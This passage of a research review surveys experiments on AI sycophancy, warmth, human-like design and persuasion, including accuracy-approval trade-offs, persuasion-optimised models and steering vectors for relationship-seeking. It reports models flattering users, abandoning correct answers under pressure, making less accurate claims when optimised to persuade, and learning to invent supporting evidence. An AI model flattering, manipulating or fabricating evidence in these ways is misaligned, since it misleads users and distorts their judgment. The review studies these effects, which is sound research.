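This is evidence against one premise of the case for a limit, that liking an adviser increases its influence. The label raised approval about as much as flattery did but had no detectable effect on influence. In these disputes, what the adviser said seems to have mattered much more than what people thought of the adviser. The result also means that telling users they are talking to an AI won't protect them from its flattery, even though the disclosure lowers their trust.

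Perceived objectivity may differ from likeability in this respect, because people who thought the adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its endorsement. The researchers measured this belief but did not vary it experimentally, so something else about these people could explain the difference. If seeing an adviser as objective does increase its influence, flattery is hard to guard against, because users don't seem to see it as bias. In the live chats, participants spontaneously described the flattering model as fair or objective in 7 percent of their written comments, about as often as the critical one (8 percent).

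### A firmer model that people liked less

Naveed and Fain tested whether people would prefer a model that sticks to correct answers. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no added instructions. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly, keep its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it, and skip unnecessary praise. The mildly sycophantic version was told to open with agreement and raise any concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic version was told never to call the user wrong.

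In the test of accuracy under pressure, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer to questions from a test of common misconceptions. Separately, 200 people each talked with one version about three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The last two columns of the table show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one, on five-point scales.

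| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Rating for respect | Rating for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The instructions changed how easily the model gave way but didn't affect its knowledge. All four versions did about equally well on general-knowledge questions that nobody disputed. The version that gave way least struck participants as the least respectful and satisfying, and they trusted it about half a point less than the default.

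Naveed and Fain found that instructions which made a model more reliable on one task made it less popular on another. They call this an accuracy–approval gap, but the participants never saw the misconception questions used to measure accuracy, and the policies they discussed have no agreed right answer. Nobody in the study knowingly preferred a false answer to a true one.

The instructions also changed several things at once. The objective version disagreed more, but it was also briefer, blunter and sparing with praise, and any of these could have lowered its ratings. A model that challenges viewpoints may score lower on the respect question, which was about whether the model had treated the participant's viewpoint respectfully. People were still fairly satisfied with the objective version, giving it an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default.

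### Little sign of harm, or of benefit

Naveed and Fain found little evidence that flattery impaired judgment in these discussions. Participants changed their rating of a policy in 36 to 39 percent of discussions, whichever version they talked to. The clearest difference was in confidence, which fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent with the default. Even this is uncertain, because the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

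People who talked to the objective version also moved slightly towards disagreeing with the policies, but this shift doesn't make their opinions any better. All three statements called for reform, so a model that raises objections would probably push people towards disagreement.

In a second study, Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft, got feedback from one of the four versions at least twice, and revised the draft themselves. Another AI model, which was not told which version had given the feedback, then graded the drafts from 0 to 5.

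The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points in all four groups and ended up practically equal in quality. People with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but their emails were no better. Based on the confidence interval, the objective version is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about 0.2 points over the default.

This result counts against a limit, because a blunter assistant that is less pleasant and doesn't improve the work leaves its users worse off. However, this was a mild test of flattery. Nearly two thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and the task was simple. All four versions of the assistant also had instructions to help participants improve their writing, which may have left less room for empty praise. Flattery could do more damage to a business plan or a medical decision, where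 a user may not notice the fault without help.

### Why extra flattery may not win extra approval

In the policy discussions, people rated the two sycophantic versions little or no higher than the default. The strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points higher than the default for respect and 0.12 points lower for satisfaction. Only about 50 people used each version, so the study could have missed a modest gain. Still, the ratings show no sign of the steady rise one would expect if people simply wanted as much agreement as possible.

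The default model was already quite flattering, which probably explains part of this. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, users told the model that they really liked a text before asking for feedback on it. Excluding ties, the default's feedback became more positive 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than with either sycophantic version, compared with 65 percent for the objective version. Telling the model to flatter more could therefore change little, and the default's ratings, already above 4 out of 5, had little room to rise.

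Some kinds of flattery may also put people off. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that divides sycophancy, as users perceive it, into three parts. People tended to view a model favourably when they found it excited and unfavourably when they found it obsequious. Their reaction to uncritical agreement was mixed. A developer who increased all three could gain approval through the excitement and lose it through the obsequiousness.

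Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested the effects of agreement and warmth separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o, after a trial had shown that opinion on the subject was fairly evenly split. The model began every conversation with a balanced overview, then either shifted to the participant's side or kept presenting both sides. In each case, it either gave warm praise or kept a neutral, professional tone.

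People found the model less authentic when it both praised them and shifted to their side than when it did only one of these. Among people who got praise, the model that shifted scored 3.55 for authenticity on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.03 for the model that stayed balanced. In the neutral tone, the model that shifted scored higher, at 4.09 compared with 3.71. Twenty-six people who got both praise and agreement wrote sceptical comments. One compared the model to a "yes man", and others complained that it agreed with everything and added no information of its own.

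By contrast, some people credited their own arguments when the model subtly shifted towards their view. One, a 26-year-old man, thought the chatbot agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming. Sun explains in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* that people often recognise excessive flattery but can miss subtler adaptation.

These differences are small, and the evidence for the effect on trust is indirect. Sun and Wang found a direct effect on how authentic the model seemed, then inferred statistically that this affected trust. Participants also rated the praising model as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81), so many of them may barely have noticed the praise. But the result resembles the one exception Cheng and colleagues found for the friendly voice, where endorsement raised moral trust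 less.

If the pattern is real, it complicates the proposal to make models less warm. Removing a sycophantic model's praise but leaving its agreement would make it less charming and possibly more convincing, because praise may usefully put users on guard. The same results are encouraging for a model that is warm but holds its position, since people found it about as authentic as the neutral model that shifted to agree with them.

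The experiments also suggest that approval follows a curve rather than the toy model's straight line, where each extra unit of pleasingness raises ratings by the same amount, w. Approval would rise steeply as an AI model stops being blunt, then level off, and perhaps fall once the flattery is obvious. On the flat part, a developer could remove some sycophancy and lose hardly any approval. But Naveed and Fain tested nothing between their objective version and the default, so it isn't clear how far a developer could go before ratings dropped.

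### Validation and one-sided facts

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the first experiment had 1,083 Americans talk briefly with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a chatbot told to validate their views, and a third with one that questioned those views. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Participants rated their position and certainty before and after the conversation.

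Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. A one-sided choice of facts made their views more extreme, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. If this holds more widely, an assistant could acknowledge a person's point of view and still present the evidence on both sides, keeping much of the pleasure and avoiding much of the distortion. In the toy model, validation has a high w and one-sidedness has a high c.

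However, validation can be harmful in some conversations. In a political dispute, a model can call a concern understandable and then supply the opposing facts. But in a personal quarrel, the user often wants to know whether his behaviour was acceptable, so validating it may itself mislead him.

The results on political views also seem to conflict with two of the other experiments. Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in how often people changed their opinions, and Sun and Wang found no overall change in attitudes to driverless cars. One likely reason is that both studies had only about 50 people in each group. Another is what they measured. Sycophancy should push supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions, so the average attitude can stay the same while both sides become more extreme. Counting how often opinions change has a similar drawback, because it doesn't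 distinguish moves towards the extreme from moves towards the middle.

Sun and Wang looked at whether people kept or strengthened their initial position. The share who did was highest with the neutral model that shifted to the user's side, at 73 percent, and lowest with the neutral model that stayed balanced, at 57 percent. This fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues, but the support is weak because the average size of the change was slightly smaller with the models that shifted. Sun and Wang also treat the result as exploratory.

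People's views of their own conduct seem easier to change than their views on policy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single reply shifted judgments of an imagined dispute by up to two points. Participants had no earlier opinion of that dispute, whereas most people have heard arguments about gun control for years. The effect was half as large when participants discussed their own conflicts, which they had presumably made up their minds about to some extent. An assistant may therefore have the most influence when a person is still deciding what to think, which is also when people tend to ask for advice.

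### What one paid session can't show

All of these experiments measured people's views within minutes of the conversation. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised to the person they had quarrelled with, or whether those who were flattered regretted not apologising. The effect might have disappeared within a week, or a friend might have changed their minds. Repeated conversations could also strengthen or weaken people's reactions. The chats with Sun and Wang's models averaged about six minutes, and people may tire of the same praise after a month. Experiments lasting weeks can test for these changes.

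Ratings from paid participants are also an imperfect guide to what people choose. In most of these experiments, each person used only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. They couldn't switch to a rival, and they had a reason to finish even if the conversation bored them. They could also say they would use the model again without having to do so. In an early version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might also like flattery less if they recognized it, just as they lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. Participants rated the model before they learned that the researchers had fixed its stance.

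The participants differ from the people critics worry about most. Cheng and colleagues, Naveed and Fain, and Sun and Wang all recruited people in the United States, with average ages between 34 and 40. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits because they had no such conflict to discuss. We can therefore learn little from the results about someone who is in an abusive relationship, losing touch with reality or talking to a chatbot for hours every night. Flattery might affect such people much more, but it would be hard to justify randomly assigning them to a model that tells them they are right.

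## Experiments on whether warmth and human-like design increase persuasion

People are more willing to agree to a request from someone they like. Social psychologists call this the liking principle, which Robert Cialdini made famous as a basic tool of persuasion. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reviews related research linking shared opinions to liking, cooperation and persuasion among humans. If the principle also holds for language models, a developer could reduce a model's influence by making it less likeable.

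In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and Wang (2020) had a chatbot ask 790 people to donate to charity, giving it one of two identities and one of four ways of asking questions. Both donations and ratings of the chatbot's warmth, sincerity, confidence and competence varied with the identity people thought it had. According to *Personalized to Persuade*, people who saw the chatbot as warmer also tended to donate more. This correlation doesn't show that warmth caused the donations, because generous people may see others as warmer, and someone who has just agreed to give may think better of whoever asked.

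A better test keeps the argument the same and changes only the AI's manner. It also matters whether researchers measure persuasion (a change in what someone thinks), trust or reliance.

### What persuades people in political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a model that was trying to move them towards a set position, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

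The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. The simplest, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.3 points. An instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27 percent more. The next-best instruction beat the simple one by only 1.4 points.

Deep canvassing (a campaign method built on long, respectful conversation) and moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) both rely on understanding the listener, and both did worse than the simple instruction. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and others were trained on details such as age and party.

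Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

The researchers also optimised some models for persuasion. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This resembles approval training, but with opinion change as the reward instead of liking. For two open models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one factual claim per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claim would account for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 points. The rest could have come from better-chosen facts, clearer wording or a more likeable tone.

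The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model can therefore gain unearned influence without being charming, by making more claims than a person can check in nine minutes. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that their models learned to invent supporting evidence.

### Removing the facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with GPT-4 and then rated their confidence again. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

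| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the model argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| People know beforehand that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| The model may not use facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

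Only the last change made a clear difference. The model without facts could still say that the theory was false, and it told more stories and appealed more to empathy than the standard version, but this did not make up for the missing evidence. Costello and colleagues also found that larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument rather than rapport in the conversations.

The debate version is weaker evidence about warmth than it looks, because people expected an opponent but the model wasn't instructed to write coldly. The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from friendliness, since each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the standard effect.

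In a second experiment with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, a full conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points and a single message written for the person reduced it by 11.8. Talking about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, reduced it by 1.4. A single message leaves little time to build rapport, yet its effect was about 80 percent as large as a full conversation's. Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger advantage for conversation, which was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. Rapport may account for some of that advantage, but a conversation also gives a model time to present more facts and answer objections.

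Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with about two more points of belief change. But even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by nearly 11 points more than the control group did.

### The same case in a warmer tone

Eder and colleagues tested the liking principle more directly. They had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes talking with a GPT-5 model about a proposal on a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. They randomly gave the model an outgoing or a reserved personality, and told it to argue for or against the proposal.

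People rated the outgoing model warmer than the reserved one (3.42 versus 3.03 on a five-point scale) and talked to it slightly longer. But the two models changed people's opinions by almost the same amount, 0.198 points for the outgoing model and 0.200 for the reserved one. The study was large enough to detect a small difference, so the extra warmth probably had little or no effect on persuasion in these conversations.

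Sharing the person's opinion raised the ratings much more. People found a model that agreed with them warmer, more competent, more trustworthy and more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. A model that agrees with someone has less room to change their opinion, though it can still make them more certain. Some of the movement towards the opposing model's view may also be a statistical artefact, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Still, the result suggests that people's ratings of how persuasive a model is are not a reliable measure of its influence.

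In *Personalized to Persuade*, warmth seemed to make an assistant less persuasive. The 407 participants, also in the UK, read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. They then talked to an assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some added greetings, praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

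The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers suggest that praise may have revealed an intention to persuade, or emojis may have made the assistant look less competent. The first explanation fits Sun and Wang's finding that praise combined with agreement made people suspicious.

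However, the evidence that warmth made the assistant less persuasive is weak. The effect was smaller than the study could reliably detect, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the answers. A safer conclusion is that greetings and emojis didn't make the assistant more persuasive.

They had no detectable effect on reliance either. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54 to 60 percent rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they got. The plain assistant could therefore lead more than half of these people to overrule the experts without flattering them or knowing anything about them. However, the scenario had no right answer and nobody would suffer from a bad decision, so people may have changed their minds more easily than they would in real life.

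Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot can also change moral judgments without being especially well liked. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong, most of them young adults, rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment, and four with another that talked about non-moral matters.

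When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with about half of the participants, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings didn't change after the neutral conversations. Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing.

The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the sample was only 53 people. A study that small could also have missed a modest difference in liking. It shows that a chatbot can be influential without being liked more than a neutral one, but extra liking might still add to its influence.

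### When people can't judge the answer

The best evidence that warmth does increase influence comes from *The Decision to Verify*. In this experiment, 199 people answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Beside each question they saw an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. They could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, search the web or consult another AI model. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

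Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers rewritten with an opening "Amazing question!", emojis and a friendly offer to continue. When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Someone with a 50 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67 percent chance with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 52 to 80 percent.

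The paper emphasises wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant (p = 0.030). But the effect for right answers was almost the same size and only just missed significance (p = 0.057), so warmth seems to have increased acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally. This suggests the tone itself swayed people, by the earlier test for whether warmth informs or exploits them.

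We can use the same figures to check an earlier invented example, in which users of a plain assistant rejected 10 percent of its right answers and accepted 60 percent of its wrong ones. With the odds from this experiment, users of a warm version would reject about 5 percent of the right answers and accept about 75 percent of the wrong ones. The invented rates for the charming assistant were 5 and 80 percent, so they were reasonable. At the new rates, warmth would reduce users' mistakes if the assistant was right more than about 77 percent of the time, and increase them if it was right less often. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that warmth doesn't make the assistant itself less accurate.

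In the experiment, the warm chatbot had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. The two effects on agreement would tend to cancel out when a chatbot is right half the time, and some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one. Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people consulted other sources. That depended mostly on the person, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did.

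Warmth may have mattered here because people had little else to judge by. People discussing taxes or flood barriers can weigh the arguments, but someone who knows nothing about mirrors and elephants has to decide whether to believe the chatbot, and a friendly tone may persuade them. This explanation would need a separate test, ideally using the same questions with and without supporting reasons.

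### Names, feelings and other human touches

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) found support for the claim that human-like design makes a model seem more like a person, but little support for the claim that people then trust it too much. Warnings about human-like design usually include both claims.

In one experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked to GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Some got a chatbot with a human name, a human emoji instead of a robot one, an informal tone and a varying response speed. Others got a chatbot that was warm and empathetic and tried to build a relationship. A third group got both sets of features, and a fourth got neither.

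The version with both seemed more human, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and people wrote more to it. But they didn't trust it more. In a game with real incentives, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the averages for the most and least human-like versions were practically the same. The researchers could rule out all but a small difference. They think trust didn't increase because people found the chatbot more human but no more competent.

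The average effects may not hold in every country. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's stated trust and their wish to use AI again. In Japan, the version with the name and informal tone but without the added warmth reduced both. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so these differences are tentative.

People also have little reason to rely on a chatbot when they're chatting about food, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues caution that results might differ for medical or financial advice. They prevented the chatbot from deceiving people, so it couldn't claim to have a brother or to have felt lonely. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the human-like features that critics object to most.

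An experiment by Kadambi and colleagues with 57 participants comes closer to testing expressions of feeling. They varied two kinds of empathy in a chatbot's replies. Affective empathy means sharing someone's emotions ("I feel so sad about your sister"), and cognitive empathy means understanding them ("It sounds as if her silence is what hurts most"). Both made the chatbot seem more human. Cognitive empathy also raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust. If this holds up, a developer could remove a model's claims to feel things without losing much trust, as long as the model still showed that it understood the user.

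Human-like wording can reduce trust. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of doubt made people trust the system less and agree with its answers less often. Such wording sounds human, but it also indicates that the answer may be wrong. When the doubt is justified, expressing it brings the model's influence closer to what its reliability warrants.

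None of these experiments gave the chatbot a voice. Teng and colleagues had participants speak but had the chatbot reply in text so that vocal tone couldn't affect the results. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that a voice would have stronger effects than text, which would matter for the spoken assistants many people now use.

### Do users want human-like text?

If people dislike human-like text, a developer could make a model less human-like without making it less liked. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, developed a measure of how human a text sounds. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely a text s is to follow the words "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said":

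$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{he or she said } s)}{P(\text{it said } s)}$$

The measure gives a cheerful greeting a high score and computer code a low one. The researchers applied it to five datasets that show which answers to the same prompt were preferred. People judged the answers in four of the datasets, and an AI model judged them in the fifth. In all five, the preferred answers sounded less human on average, though the largest gap was only about 4 percent. Greetings were an exception in the dataset with the largest gap, where people preferred a friendly hello to a mechanical one.

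These comparisons don't isolate tone, so people may have been choosing honest or informative answers that happened to sound less human. In one example, a weak model answered a question about its age with "i am 30 years old", and people preferred an answer in which a model explained that it was an AI. In other examples, the less human answer got to the point sooner.

The researchers therefore trained a small Llama model to sound less human and compared it with the original on 500 prompts. Annotators preferred the less human version for 40 percent of the prompts and the original for 36 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training didn't reduce the model's overall score on a standard test. Some annotators liked the original for being friendly and engaging. One who preferred the less human version wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry".

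People's stated wishes seem to point the other way. In a separate study of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that 76 percent wanted future AI systems to be more human-like than the chatbot they had just used. But "human-like" can mean many things. When participants explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of conversation, 24 percent mentioned how well it understood their perspective, and fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned warmth. Someone could want a chatbot that converses smoothly and understands them, yet still dislike one that says it is sorry.

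This is encouraging for limits on particular features. A developer could probably remove feigned emotions and filler from many answers without losing much approval, and keep the conversational skill that people seem to want. The evidence is weaker for companion apps, because users may have chosen them for their expressions of feeling.

### How much influence would a less likeable model lose?

Making a model less warm would probably reduce its influence only slightly if it argues with evidence. Eder and colleagues' two models differed in warmth, but this did not affect how far they moved opinions. The plain flood-barrier assistant led more than half of the people who had approved the experts' budget to reject it. Costello and colleagues did cut a model's influence by about two thirds, but they did it by removing its facts and arguments, which would also remove most of what makes an assistant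 useful.

Reducing warmth could have more effect when people can't evaluate the answer they ask for. The quiz experiment suggests that a neutral tone would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. If the model is usually right, this could do more harm than good.

Most of these experiments added warmth to a model that was already fairly friendly. On seven-point scales, people rated the neutral chatbot in the quiz 4.8 for warmth and the neutral flood-barrier assistants 4.5. A developer can therefore learn more from these results about removing emojis and praise than about making a model cold. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth affected trust mainly at its lowest setting, so a cold model might lose influence, including influence it deserved, and these comparisons couldn't detect that loss.

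The liking principle may also depend on a relationship that can't form in a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. A person who has confided in the same assistant for months might give its advice more weight than any of these participants did. Even then, if models become more persuasive by making more claims and getting more of them wrong, developers would do more good by making those claims accurate than by making the model less pleasant.

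## Experiments lasting weeks: liking, attachment and other relationships

Someone who enjoys a first conversation with a friendly chatbot may be bored with it a month later, or may have come to need it. Researchers have begun to test this by assigning people a model to talk to for three or four weeks. These experiments can also show whether how much people like a model diverges from how much they want to use it, as happens in some addictions.

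### A dial for relationship-seeking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to adjust in small steps how strongly a model's replies encouraged a bond with the user, without changing its other abilities. Their version of this relationship-seeking behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. It covers some of the features that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues left out.

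As a language model reads a message, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here h is the model's normal activations, v is the steering vector and λ sets the strength and direction of steering. At λ = 1 the vector pushes the model towards relationship-seeking at full strength, at −1 it pushes equally strongly away from it, and at 0 the model behaves as usual.

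To find v, the researchers generated about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. An algorithm then adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner ("act more like a tool"), models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test, 297 people found the model steadily more sociable and personal as λ rose, with little change in its coherence.

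Turning up the dial also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. The main experiment only used settings between −1 and 1, but its friendlier models probably also agreed with people more, so friendliness may not explain all of the results.

### Four weeks with a friendlier or colder model

A cross-section of 2,028 UK adults signed up, and 1,996 completed at least one conversation. Each person was randomly assigned a model at one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the others debated UK policy. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

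The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking models (points) |
|---|---|
| The model is engaging | +7.4 |
| The model is likeable | +5.4 |
| The model is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
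| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Wanting to consult the model, or acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

People liked the model most at λ = 0.5 and less at λ = 1, the friendliest setting. There were hints of this drop in the short experiments. Kirk and colleagues compare it to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A developer who cared only about approval would therefore have a reason to stop at a moderate setting, but people also grew most attached at that setting.

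The advantage of relationship-seeking models also shrank. People rated them 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding models in the first session and 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Boredom explains only about half of the drop. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, so people were also getting used to those models.

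This partly answers the worry that users would abandon a less charming assistant, because some of its disadvantage disappears with time. But these participants were paid to come back. Outside the experiment, some might have switched to another product before they grew to like the colder model.

### What first-session ratings miss

Developers usually collect people's preferences within a single conversation, and relationship-seeking is most appealing in the first one. If a developer estimated w, the toy model's credit for pleasingness, from the first session, the value for relationship-seeking would be nearly three times as high as an estimate from the twentieth. Training on first-session ratings would therefore reward this behaviour much more than users' later opinions justify.

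Collecting ratings later would reduce the problem but not reverse the preference, since people still found the friendlier models more engaging after four weeks. If both trends had continued in a straight line, people would have found the two kinds of model equally engaging in about the seventh week. But such trends usually flatten out, and the experiment ended too early to tell whether these would.

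Models have been moving toward the behaviour that people rate highest in a first session. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had an AI grader score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of λ = 0.28, a little over halfway from ordinary Llama to the dose people liked most. Approval training or deliberate decisions about personality could explain this trend, and the analysis can't separate the two.

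### Did people want the model more as they liked it less?

Kirk and colleagues think liking and wanting diverged. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and faster with the friendlier models, even as those models became less engaging. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on. Early excitement fades in human friendships too, but friends normally come to understand each other better.

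The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking, because people can be sad that something is over without being driven to seek it again. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, and it appeared with cold models as well as warm ones. Some may have been sorry that a paid study was ending, since 93 percent said they had enjoyed it. Their intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of wanting. It was higher after a month with a relationship-seeking model, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later.

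The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants choose, at the end, whether to leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. After a month 44 percent stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session. That would put the single-session figure near 28 percent, so the paper's phrase "twice as likely" overstates the difference. The two groups also came from separate studies, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. Averaged over the doses, participants were no more likely to stay to say goodbye to friendlier models than to colder ones.

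Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking for the model and sadness at parting from it had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45 percent of people and both fell in 18 percent. In 14 percent, liking rose while sadness fell. In the other 23 percent, sadness rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. About one more person was in this last group for every 23 given a friendlier model instead of a colder one. When the friendlier model also discussed emotional matters and the colder one discussed policy, it was one more for every 11.

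"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a slight dip in liking and a slight rise in sadness are enough to qualify. It doesn't show that anyone lost control of their use or suffered because of it.

### No healthier and no sicker

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. For emotional health, the confidence interval excludes all but tiny effects, of up to about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

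These results count against both people who defend warmth as a source of comfort and critics who expect it to do harm. Mood was better straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but that benefit shrank over the month and did not appear in the questionnaires. There was no sign of harm either. If value means health after a month, the toy model's cost of pleasingness, c, was close to zero for relationship-seeking, and training that rewards relationship-seeking wastes effort without making people worse off.

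The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional issues ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Their emotional health was about the same as the single-session group's, while the policy group's was better, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. But the comparison with the single-session group isn't randomised.

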